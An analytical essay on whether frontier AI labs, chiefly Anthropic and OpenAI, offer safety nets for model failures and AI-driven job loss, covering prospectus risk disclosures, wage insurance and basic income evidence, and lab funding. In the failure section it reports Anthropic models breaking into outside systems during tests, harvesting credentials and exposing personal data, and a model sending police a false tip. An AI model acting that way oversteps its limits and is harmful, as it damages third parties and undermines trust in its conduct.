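# Whether frontier AI labs are building safety nets against their own failures

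## What counts as a failure, and how to judge a safeguard

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell access to their models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Businesses, schools and government offices start to rely on a new model after its release, often within weeks.

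The people who run these companies say that a release could go badly wrong, and they expect their models to take over a good deal of paid work. If they are even partly right, people may need help after a failure or the loss of a job. A safety net is money or services that reach people after they have suffered harm or lost income. A safeguard is any arrangement that prevents a harm, limits it or pays for it, so a lab can have many safeguards without having a safety net.

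In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a long list of what could go wrong. It filed this prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 because it wants to sell shares to the public. Of the prospectus's 335 pages, 93 deal with risks to the shareholders' investment, by the count of Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The rocket company SpaceX used 38 pages to describe such risks.

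A prospectus is good evidence of which risks a company has foreseen, but it doesn't forecast that they will happen. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a risk out, so lawyers tend to include everything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the document, calls such filings mostly boilerplate and accuses Anthropic of playing the danger down. Even so, the list would make it hard for Anthropic to claim later that nobody had imagined these harms. Its lawyers seem to know this. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation."

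### Four ways a release can go badly

The model may harm its users, meaning the people and organisations that have an agreement with the lab. For example, it may give a dangerous answer about medication, or an agent with access to a bank account may move the wrong sum. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* identifies financial software and banking platforms as places where a model that operates a computer could make fraud easier. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is scrutinising OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products, as Nylen reported in *FTC Probing OpenAI, Anthropic Over Product Safety Concerns* (2026). Some harm develops slowly. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of AI harms in a project with the charity Oxfam, gives the example of a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through overreliance on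 an algorithm. By Chakravorti's reading, Anthropic mentions overreliance once in its prospectus and never mentions the loss of skills.

That doctor's patients, by contrast, are third parties, meaning people or organisations that a model harms although they have no contract with the lab. Sometimes the model's own actions cause the harm. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models got into the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in July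 2026 another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to police officials. Anthropic has also told investors about its possible liability for what agents do (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

Third parties can suffer just as badly when a model does exactly what a criminal asks. Anthropic tells investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company on malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. Victims may not care whether the model acted alone or on someone's orders, but the difference matters a great deal for who pays, because misuse involves a criminal who uses the lab's model to cause the damage and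 who has usually vanished or has no money.

Loss of service is easier to overlook, since the fault is not in the model. If a lab withdraws a model, has an outage or becomes insolvent, a school or clinic that has reorganised its work around the model must suddenly manage without it. Anthropic's terms for schools let it end a school's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it believes there is misuse. A government can cause the same loss. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them use it for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that part of the dispute is still in court. On insolvency, Mills describes computing contracts that require Anthropic to make minimum payments whatever the demand, and a warning that one missed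 obligation could trigger defaults elsewhere and jeopardise its access to computing infrastructure. Customers would then lose the service when the lab was least able to help them.

The remaining possibility is that the model works as intended and displaces workers faster than they can adjust. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because a machine now does the work or nobody needs it any more. If a model balances a firm's accounts correctly, testers have no defect to find, and the bookkeeper it replaces will usually have nobody to sue, because the law does not generally treat losing a livelihood to a better product as a wrong.

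Anyone asking whether a safeguard would help the people affected by a release has to count displaced workers such as the bookkeeper, because they lose wages whether or not the lab owes them compensation. There is a serious case for leaving displacement out, but it concerns who owes what. Tractor makers did not compensate farmhands, and most people are glad to have tractors. If innovators had to pay everyone their innovations hurt, there would be less innovation.

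The labs also expect job displacement. Anthropic lists it among the risks in its prospectus, according to Chakravorti, though he reports no estimate of its size. In the same document, the company predicts that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", more than industrialisation or electricity did. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts every harm as a possible cost to itself. By that measure, a bookkeeper's lost wages matter only if they lead to a lawsuit or a new regulation.

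Displacement also differs from the other failures in that it grows as models work better. Testing that makes a model more reliable protects users and third parties, but it also makes the model a better substitute for an employee. So a lab could do excellent work on preventing harm from model failures and still leave people who lose their jobs to reliable models no better off, or slightly worse off.

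### Prevention, response and compensation

Most of what labs call safety is prevention. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and write policies about when they would hold a model back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations suggest a need for more testing, even though this could hurt its competitive position. Anthropic also publishes risk reports assessing how far its models pose certain catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the company's efforts to contain them.

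Emergency response begins once prevention has failed. The lab shuts off the model and warns the people whose data it exposed, while the hospital goes back to paper. Compensation comes later and covers some of the loss with money. Only part of emergency response belongs to the safety net. Sending engineers to rebuild a hospital's records does, because it is a service that reaches people after the harm, whereas switching off the model only stops things from getting worse.

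Model tests and safety policies provide no compensation. If a model passes every test and then harms a patient, the test results don't entitle the patient to any money. This would matter less if prevention were reliable, but Anthropic concedes, in a passage that ABC News quotes, that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got round them before. The company's risk assessments also largely omit job displacement. A commenter in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that when Anthropic's risk report covers AI that automates AI research, it considers shifts of power between nations and humans losing control, but not disruption of the labour market.

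Still, prevention is at least as important as compensation, because money can't remedy some of the harms on Anthropic's list. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no one left to compensate, and no payment can bring back someone who died in an engineered epidemic. Only prevention can address harms like these. Compensation matters for the many less severe harms, where the victims survive and have bills to pay.

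### Six questions for any safeguard

Companies and governments can describe almost any arrangement as protection. What it is worth to a particular person depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Whom does it cover, and for what loss?
2. Has someone set the money aside, or only promised it?
3. What triggers payment?
4. Who decides?
5. Can anyone withdraw it?
6. How large is it beside the likely loss?

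Many arrangements fall short on coverage. An indemnity, for example, is a contractual promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs. It can be valuable to the customer who signed the contract but does nothing for a stranger whose records the customer's agent has deleted.

For financial safeguards, the important distinction is between a pledge and a set-aside. A pledge is a public promise of money or shares that nobody outside the lab can yet claim. A set-aside is money or shares that the lab has already moved into a separate fund or legal entity. The two may look alike while the lab prospers, but if it fails, its creditors will go after whatever it still owns, including anything it pledged but had not yet handed over.

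The trigger is the event that makes a payment due. "The employer has ended the job" is a much better trigger than "serious disruption from AI", because people could argue for years about whether serious disruption had happened. A vague trigger also gives more power to whoever decides claims, and a lab that decides claims against itself saves money each time it refuses one.

Voluntary arrangements are weakest at stopping a lab from withdrawing them. Anthropic's safety policy shows why, even though it is meant to prevent failures and involves no payments. Earlier versions tied precautions to fixed safety levels. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says their main value to outsiders was that they bound Anthropic to keep its word when that became difficult, or else admit that it hadn't. Version 3 allows more flexibility. Mowshowitz reports the defence that the new version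 still forces the company to reduce risks, but he rejects it because he thinks a lab can always write a safety case that convinces itself. Either way, Anthropic was free to rewrite the policy, and it would be equally free to rewrite a promise of money unless it had given someone outside the company the power to enforce it.

An invented example shows how the questions apply. A bookkeeper earned $50,000 a year until her employer gave the work to a model that does it well. A lab has granted $10 million to economists who study AI and employment. The lab holds a large cash reserve, and its chief executive has said that the lab would help displaced workers. The bookkeeper lives in a US state with ordinary unemployment insurance, which is a legal entitlement.

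| | Research grant | Company reserve | Legal entitlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers, and for what loss | The economists; none of her losses | Whomever the lab chooses to help | Workers who lose a job through no fault of their own; part of their wages |
| Set aside or promised | The university already has the money | Promised; the cash still belongs to the lab | The state owes it by law and taxes employers to fund it |
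| Trigger | A successful research proposal | None, until the lab names one | The loss of the job, followed by a claim |
| Who decides | The lab and the university | The lab's managers | A state agency, with a right of appeal |
| Withdrawal | Hard to claw back, but the lab need not renew it | At any time | Only through a change in the law |
| Size beside her loss | Nothing reaches her | Possibly large, possibly nothing | A fraction of her pay, for about six months in most states |

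Only the entitlement gives her something she can insist on, and it is modest. The grant may do some good indirectly if the research persuades a legislature to raise benefits, but that would come too late to help with this year's rent.

The reserve is the hard case, because the sums can be enormous. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If a million people lost jobs like the bookkeeper's, their lost pay would come to $50 billion a year, and $131 billion would replace it for more than two and a half years. With five million people, the money would last about six months. But others already have claims on it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from an amended version of the prospectus, that Anthropic's computing commitments stand at $895.4 billion, nearly seven times the cash. Future revenue may well cover most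 of those bills, so the company isn't necessarily short of money. Still, the bookkeeper has only a chief executive's remark to rely on, and would come after suppliers with contracts.

### Who should provide

One view is that labs should provide a safety net voluntarily, because they know their products best and can pay quickly, without waiting for a legislature to act or a court to find fault. Some have also committed themselves to purposes beyond profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, and Delaware law also requires it to consider "those materially affected" by its conduct. But a company can weigh people's interests without paying them, and a lab that paid generously would bear a cost that its rivals avoided. Anthropic seems to apply similar reasoning to slowing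 down. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will not hold back on its own and wants the whole industry to move together. The same competitive pressure probably applies to compensation.

Others want governments to pay from general taxation. Governments already run unemployment insurance and disaster relief, and they can support a person who loses her job without proving which company's model replaced her, which may be impossible. It is also somewhat fair for the whole economy to bear the losses from AI if the whole economy gains from it. Critics reply that taxpayers would then cover the damage while shareholders kept the profits, and that a lab has less reason to be careful if it doesn't pay for the harm it causes. This second objection is strong for harm to users and third parties, but weaker for job displacement, because more careful testing doesn't reduce it.

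The third position is that the law should make the labs pay, through lawsuits, compulsory insurance or a levy. A rule that binds every lab keeps generous labs from being put at a disadvantage, and it stays in force if a lab's management changes or loses interest. Opponents say that heavy duties could delay useful products and entrench the largest companies, which can best afford them. National law is also hard to apply to foreign labs. Nor can the law make a lab pay money it doesn't have. Anthropic itself warns that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

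At least one lab accepts some compulsion. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic has asked for mandatory checks on AI. But these checks are meant to prevent harm, and a government could impose all of them without giving victims any right to compensation.

A person can consistently hold different views about the four failures. They might want the law to make a lab pay when its agent breaks into a stranger's computer, because the company responsible and the cost of the damage can be identified. They might also want taxpayers to support the bookkeeper, because no court could trace the loss of that job to a particular model.

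## Support for displaced workers: what is needed and what the labs fund

The support the bookkeeper needs depends mostly on how long she stays out of work. If she finds a similar job within two months, a few benefit payments will be enough. If employers have stopped hiring bookkeepers, she needs a new occupation or a new source of income, either of which costs far more. Nobody knows which kind of support she will need on the day she loses her job.

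### Matching the help to the length of the job loss

Advance notice is the cheapest help, because it lets people look for work while they still earn a wage. US employers must give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth on the history of aid to people who lost their jobs to imports, recommends incentives for firms to warn workers earlier. Notice alone is enough only for people who can move to a new job quickly. The bookkeeper probably wouldn't get notice, since letting one person go isn't a mass layoff.

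Unemployment insurance suits someone who will be back at work within a few months. But according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, millions of workers whom AI may affect would get nothing from it unless the rules change.

Governments can extend unemployment insurance when jobs are scarce. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic showing that longer benefits did little to discourage job searching and helped families keep up essential spending. Extended benefits might therefore support people who are out of work for about a year, if states can deliver them. Many could not during the pandemic, when their old computer systems were overwhelmed and emergency extensions took months.

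Wage insurance covers part of the gap in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Suppose a bookkeeper who used to earn $50,000 finds office work at $42,000. A scheme that pays half the difference would give her $4,000 a year, typically for two years. Wage insurance suits people whose skills have lost value but who can still find work, and it pays nothing to those who find no job.

Retraining is for people whose occupation is disappearing while other employers have vacancies. It can take months or years, and trainees need money to live on in the meantime. It also requires guessing which jobs will still exist when the course ends, which gets harder if AI keeps improving.

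If job losses last for years, only long-term income support will be enough. This could be a monthly payment to people who have used up their unemployment benefits, or a basic income paid to everyone, whether or not they work. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, most other measures would stop helping because they depend on workers having jobs to go back to.

### Sixty years of trade assistance

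The best evidence on these instruments comes from trade policy. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The argument was that the country as a whole would gain from trade and could therefore afford to support the minority who lost. People now make roughly the same argument about AI.

According to Equitable Growth's account, officials then went more than six years without approving any of the 26 applications they received, because Congress had tightened the rules during negotiations and the commission in charge interpreted them even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009 and let it lapse in 2022.

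Economists disagree about whether the programme helped the people it did reach. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income while training that Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per person. The economist Benjamin Hyman later found a better comparison. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. Workers who got in and retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied and then earned $50,000 more over ten years.

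Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. A four-year study counts all of the cost of training but only some of the gain, and Mathematica's four years also included the Great Recession. Hyman's method better accounts for the possibility that participants differed from other workers to begin with. Even so, the gains he found faded over time in states where training was short, so a quick course may not help much.

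Broader evidence on retraining is less encouraging. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* mentions a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. Anthropic's framework describes the record of traditional government retraining as mixed, but cites significant income gains from shorter courses that train people for particular employers and sectors.

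The programme did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

The results for wage insurance are stronger. Workers in the trade programme aged 50 or over could choose it instead of compulsory training and extended unemployment benefits. It paid up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit to measure the insurance's effect on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Workers who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are otherwise similar, so a jump in employment at 50 suggests that the insurance caused it. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so the economists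 corrected for this by looking for the same jump among workers whose petitions the government had refused.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this effect disappeared by the fourth. Over four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, a large gain compared with the $68,630 that workers just under the age limit earned on average. The insurance also paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

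These results call for some caution. The workers were all around 50, and the insurance made them no more likely to switch industries. Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost estimate might not hold if the scheme covered a much larger share of displaced workers. If a million people with subsidised wages compete for the same vacancies, some will take jobs that others would have got. An earlier paper, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), used data from Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and the trade programme's training might have similar effects in the long run.

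Trials abroad went less well, perhaps because of their rules. Canada offered 75% of the gap but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few took part.

### A trial of unconditional cash

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long thought that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers. He helped fund the largest American trial of the idea, which the nonprofit OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. The trial cost $60 million, of which Altman gave $14 million and OpenAI $10 million, according to TechSpot. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey gave $15 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food*.

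People who got the larger payments worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and labour force participation fell by roughly 2%, according to *What Happens When You Just Give People Money?* (2026), a blog post on the results. Their income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported. So cash on this scale didn't make most people stop working, but it didn't get them better jobs either. Gizmodo quotes the researchers as finding "no impact on quality of employment", and they could rule out even small improvements. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these effects faded in the second and third, according to OpenResearch's report, which Al-Sibai quotes.

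This evidence doesn't settle whether a basic income would work for the bookkeeper. The trial mostly measured how poor people behaved with an extra $12,000 a year, whereas she has lost $50,000 a year. A fair test for her would replace most of the wages of people who had recently lost their jobs, and it would cost several times as much per person.

### How many jobs has AI taken?

Nobody knows how many workers AI has displaced or will displace. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported in early June 2026 that the latest US unemployment rate was 4.3%, which is low by historical standards. At the end of that month, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) found no consensus on AI's effects so far. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* still described the pace and size of AI job losses as uncertain.

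The clearest warning sign is among young people. Anthropic cites two studies, one of them its own, as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Interest rates, tariffs and over-hiring during the pandemic may also have hurt junior staff, and Brookings likewise notes that AI's effects are hard to separate from other causes.

Layoff announcements are poor evidence for or against the claim that AI is displacing workers. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May and gave a pivot to AI as the reason. AI may now do the work, or Meta may have wanted the money for AI. Meta may also have hired too many people and preferred a flattering explanation, which critics call "AI washing". Layoff announcements also leave out the jobs that a firm never advertises because a model does the work. A graduate who can't find a first job usually can't claim unemployment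 insurance, because they haven't lost a job.

Forecasts vary even more. *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (Boak, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million US jobs within five years. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya told Axios that such talk is overblown and that AI may create more work than it destroys. A low unemployment rate today fits both views because firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so safety nets have to be designed for either outcome.

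### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework consists mostly of proposals for the US government, arranged in tiers tied to the unemployment rate. Before any tier applies, Anthropic wants better statistics on AI and employment, compulsory reporting by labs and other firms, a small government unit to track the effects, and unemployment insurance systems that can cope with a surge of claims.

The first tier applies when unemployment is about 5%, which looks normal, but people are losing and changing jobs faster than they can adapt. Its main proposal is an investment account for every American, to which the government and others could contribute, perhaps with shares in AI companies. Anthropic says these accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term because they need years to grow. The tier also includes government-funded wage insurance, tax credits for firms that move staff into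 new roles, grants for training with specific employers, easier entry to licensed occupations and better job matching. Wage insurance would help the bookkeeper soonest, if she found a job. Anthropic cites encouraging results for wage insurance in the United States and acknowledges that those from Canada and Germany are weaker.

At about 10% unemployment, the level of a severe recession, the emphasis shifts to income support. Longer unemployment benefits would start automatically, on the same terms in every state, and workers in the hardest-hit industries would get extra help. People who had used up their benefits, and new entrants who couldn't find work after a documented search, would receive monthly payments for basic needs, with more for those who took jobs in fields such as nursing, childcare or infrastructure. These payments would help graduates whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover.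 Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they bind every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market" to the others.

Anthropic gives no figure for the third tier, which the framework defines as unemployment above historical peaks. Huamani quotes the company's word for it, "unprecedented". Unemployment benefits would last longer and gradually move towards a common floor, so after some years a former lawyer and a former cleaner would receive about the same. Wage insurance would become more generous, and the government would pay for more work in caring and community jobs. Anthropic also lists basic income, public investment funds and several possible taxes, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

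This is a serious document that discusses the weaknesses of its own ideas more than company policy papers usually do. The problem is that its trigger is the unemployment rate, and the bookkeeper has to pay her rent however many other people are out of work. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so going from 4.3% to 10% would mean nearly 10 million more unemployed. She could be among the first million to lose their jobs and wait years for the second tier. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, but it doesn't say what levels of these should trigger action.

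The tiers also do not oblige Anthropic to do anything. The company says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but does not say how much or when.

### Acting earlier, or for everyone

Brookings sorts the options by what they do into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes slow automation, as Illinois did when it banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI. Steers push employers and workers towards safer choices, and bills in New York would do this by taxing firms that replace staff or denying those firms subsidies. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, help people who lose their jobs. Shifts change the role of work in people's lives, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of some of the wealth from AI.

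Brookings and Anthropic disagree mainly about when to slow automation. Brookings would start now, while Anthropic would wait until unemployment reached recession levels. There is a good argument for acting early, because slowing automation does little for people who have already lost their jobs. But there is also a good argument for waiting, because a law that protects teachers or truck drivers raises the price of their services for everyone else, and the job losses it is meant to prevent may never happen.

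Equitable Growth focuses more on how help reaches people. It draws three principles from the failures of the trade programme: commit enough money to match the losses, deliver help fast, and let workers choose their own path. The trade programme made people prove that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and some waited months or years for an answer. Equitable Growth would set a deadline for approving help after a layoff, make workers in high-risk occupations automatically eligible, and open most support to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* goes further and rejects AI-specific schemes altogether. It warns that Congress might subsidise retraining for radiologists and then find that AI had not displaced them.

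Help for all displaced workers seems clearly better for the bookkeeper, since she could easily prove that her job had ended but perhaps not that AI had ended it. Taxpayers would then support many people whom AI hadn't affected, although most of them would need the help too. Robert Litan, who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, proposes an insurance scheme, with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. He presents it as protection against AI-driven disruption in particular.

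### Where the labs' money goes

The largest identifiable sum for workers comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). That money also has to cover health research and mental health. The foundation had already committed $25 billion to similar causes, with no time frame.

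The foundation's programme for workers starts at $250 million, which appears to be part of the $1 billion, not an addition to it. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba set out three purposes: measuring AI's effects on the economy, supporting people through the transition, and developing new ways to share wealth. The foundation will pay outside organisations through grants and partnerships. Siddarth and Zaremba write that people may need easier access to unemployment insurance and broader wage insurance, among other things, but they don't say how much of the money will go to either. They expected to announce the first projects later in the year.

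Anthropic's $200 million is for research. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (July 2026), Anthropic says it will mainly support projects of $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million. At those sizes, the fund would pay for about 7 to 40 projects. Only institutions can apply. The grants are much larger than those of an earlier Anthropic programme, which offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000.

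Some of that research could give money directly to workers. The fund invites trials of guaranteed jobs, of monthly relief for people who have run out of benefits, and of unconditional income at a level people can live on. But such trials are expensive. A $30 million grant could give 333 people $30,000 a year for three years, with almost nothing left to study them. The OpenResearch trial cost twice as much, though it paid each participant far less.

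Claude Corps is a separate $150 million programme. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) describes a plan to place 1,000 fellows in charities and other organisations for a year to help them use AI. At least 400 hosts will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. The fellows will earn a wage, which most of these programmes don't offer, but they are at the start of their careers and don't need to have lost a job. The scheme also introduces hundreds of organisations to Anthropic's product, so the company may recover part of the money through new business.

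Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon are also among the main backers of RAISE US, a nonprofit that Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched in June 2026. It had secured more than $500 million toward a target of $1 billion in commitments over several years (Constantin, 2026, *RAISE US*). The launch coverage by Axios, Boak and Constantin doesn't give any lab's share, and the OpenAI Foundation could be paying its part out of its $250 million, so outsiders can't safely add RAISE US to the other totals.

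RAISE US comes closer than the research funds to directly helping workers like the bookkeeper. It will begin in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, where governments and employers will test wage insurance, career coaching, short courses and incentives to retrain staff instead of laying them off. Its policy lab will take no corporate money.

Other companies have mostly paid for training. Axios reports $50 million from Google for skilled trades and $115 million from Meta for courses that end in a guaranteed data centre job. Both should help people who can do that work, and both also supply workers the industry needs to build data centres. Companies like Amazon have spent more than $1 billion on retraining while automating their warehouses faster. The only contribution from Microsoft mentioned in this coverage is its support for RAISE US. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested large government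 payments to the public, but the coverage does not list xAI among the backers of RAISE US.

| | Announced | Research | Training or jobs | Cash for displaced workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's economic programme | $250 million | Yes, share not stated | Possible through grants | Possible through pilots, no amount stated |
| Anthropic's research fund | $200 million | All of it | Only as part of a study | Only for people in a study |
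| Claude Corps | $150 million | None announced | 1,000 one-year paid fellowships | None announced |
| RAISE US, all backers | Over $500 million | Policy lab without corporate money | Main purpose | Wage insurance pilots, no amount stated |
| Google | $50 million | None reported | Skilled trades | None reported |
| Meta | $115 million | None reported | Data centre work | None reported |

These are announced sums, which may be paid much later. The OpenAI Foundation's predecessor gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and announced a further $40.5 million in grants in December 2025, so $1 billion in a year would be a very large increase. Some Claude Corps fellows may well have been earning wages by December 2026, since applications closed in July. But none of the launch documents or news reports gives a total paid out or records a payment from any of these programmes to a displaced worker.

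### What $450 million can do

If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic spent none of their $250 million and $200 million on research and gave it all to displaced workers, a million people who had lost their jobs would get $450 each. Paying each of them $30,000 for one year would cost about $30 billion, nearly 67 times as much. The foundation's whole $25 billion commitment, including the money for health research, would cover those payments for ten months. If job losses reached the Boston Consulting Group's upper estimate, the $450 million would give each worker $18.

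The labs would reply, fairly, that their money is meant to find out what works so that governments can pay for it at full scale. Anthropic says there is too little evidence on which programmes would hold up in an economy that AI has transformed. Raimondo told Boak that she has little hope of bold action by Congress in the next few years, and that federal politicians tend to copy what has worked in the states. If a $30 million trial persuaded Congress to spend $30 billion, it would do a thousand times as much good as giving workers the $30 million directly. This is plausible because the wage insurance study gives legislators a respectable reason to think that a programme could pay for itself.

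Still, the evidence has to persuade lawmakers, and it has to arrive in time. American wage insurance produced good results, but Congress let the programme that included it lapse. Trials are also slow. If one began in 2027 and ran for three years, as OpenResearch's did, it would report in 2030, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects large disruption within the next few years. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It wants researchers to publish early results, and it suggests a "fire drill" in which a state would rapidly expand selected programmes to see whether they could cope.

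When OpenResearch published its results, supporters of guaranteed income writing in Fortune (2024) rejected its call for more studies and demanded immediate spending on cash and services. They have a point about urgency, but the evidence doesn't yet show which kind of long-term support would serve the bookkeeper best, and a government that made the wrong choice on a large scale might waste a lot of money.

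A different complaint is that funders shape research. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. She also doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough of its profits.

The OpenResearch trial is some evidence against the crude version of this worry. Altman and OpenAI helped pay for a test of an idea that Altman liked, and the researchers published lukewarm results. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* notes that they also had public money from the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation for the design and analysis. The subtler risk is in which questions get funded. A lab can fund honest work on retraining and basic income for years without paying anyone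 to study whether it should release its models more slowly. Anthropic's agenda includes some uncomfortable subjects, such as taxes on AI companies and a stronger voice for workers, but Anthropic still chooses among the proposals. RAISE US keeps corporate money out of its policy lab, so it evidently takes the worry seriously.

### What the bookkeeper could claim

At present, a displaced worker can't claim anything directly from these programmes. They fund universities, charities and other organisations, which pass support on to people in their trials. To get wage insurance from RAISE US, a worker would have to live in one of four states, take a lower-paid job and meet the pilot's rules.

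Whether the money is already set aside depends on the fund. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate legal entity, so its money is already outside the company, but none of it belongs to displaced workers. Anthropic calls its $200 million a commitment, so it remains a pledge until the company signs a grant or transfers the money. The half-billion that RAISE US describes as "secured" may include instalments its backers have not yet paid. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a plan to set aside company shares for the public, is separate from all of these.

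Institutions must apply successfully to get the money, and losing a job doesn't entitle a worker to any of it. The labs and foundations decide which applications succeed, except at RAISE US, where an independent nonprofit runs the programmes and its advisory board includes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation. A bookkeeper who loses their job can't appeal to any of these bodies. Any lab can shrink its next round of grants, and Anthropic will review Claude Corps after a year before deciding whether to continue it.

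The $450 million would pay 15,000 people $30,000 each for one year. If a million people had lost their jobs, the other 985,000 would still be relying on unemployment insurance.

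## Company shares set aside for the public

The labs' grants to date are small compared with the value of their shares. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. One per cent of that is $15 billion, more than 30 times the $450 million that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have announced for research and support for workers. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn describing how they might share such wealth, and that they call sharing it imperative because of what AI could do to people's livelihoods.

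The simplest way to set aside shares for the public is to put them in a fund. The company issues new shares and transfers them to the fund without either side paying cash. The fund can later sell the shares and spend the money, give them to a charity, or keep them in the hope that their price rises. Some companies pay their shareholders dividends, but Mowshowitz expects none from Anthropic. If he is right, a fund of Anthropic shares can help people only by selling the shares or giving them away, and the amount of help depends on what buyers will pay for them at the time.

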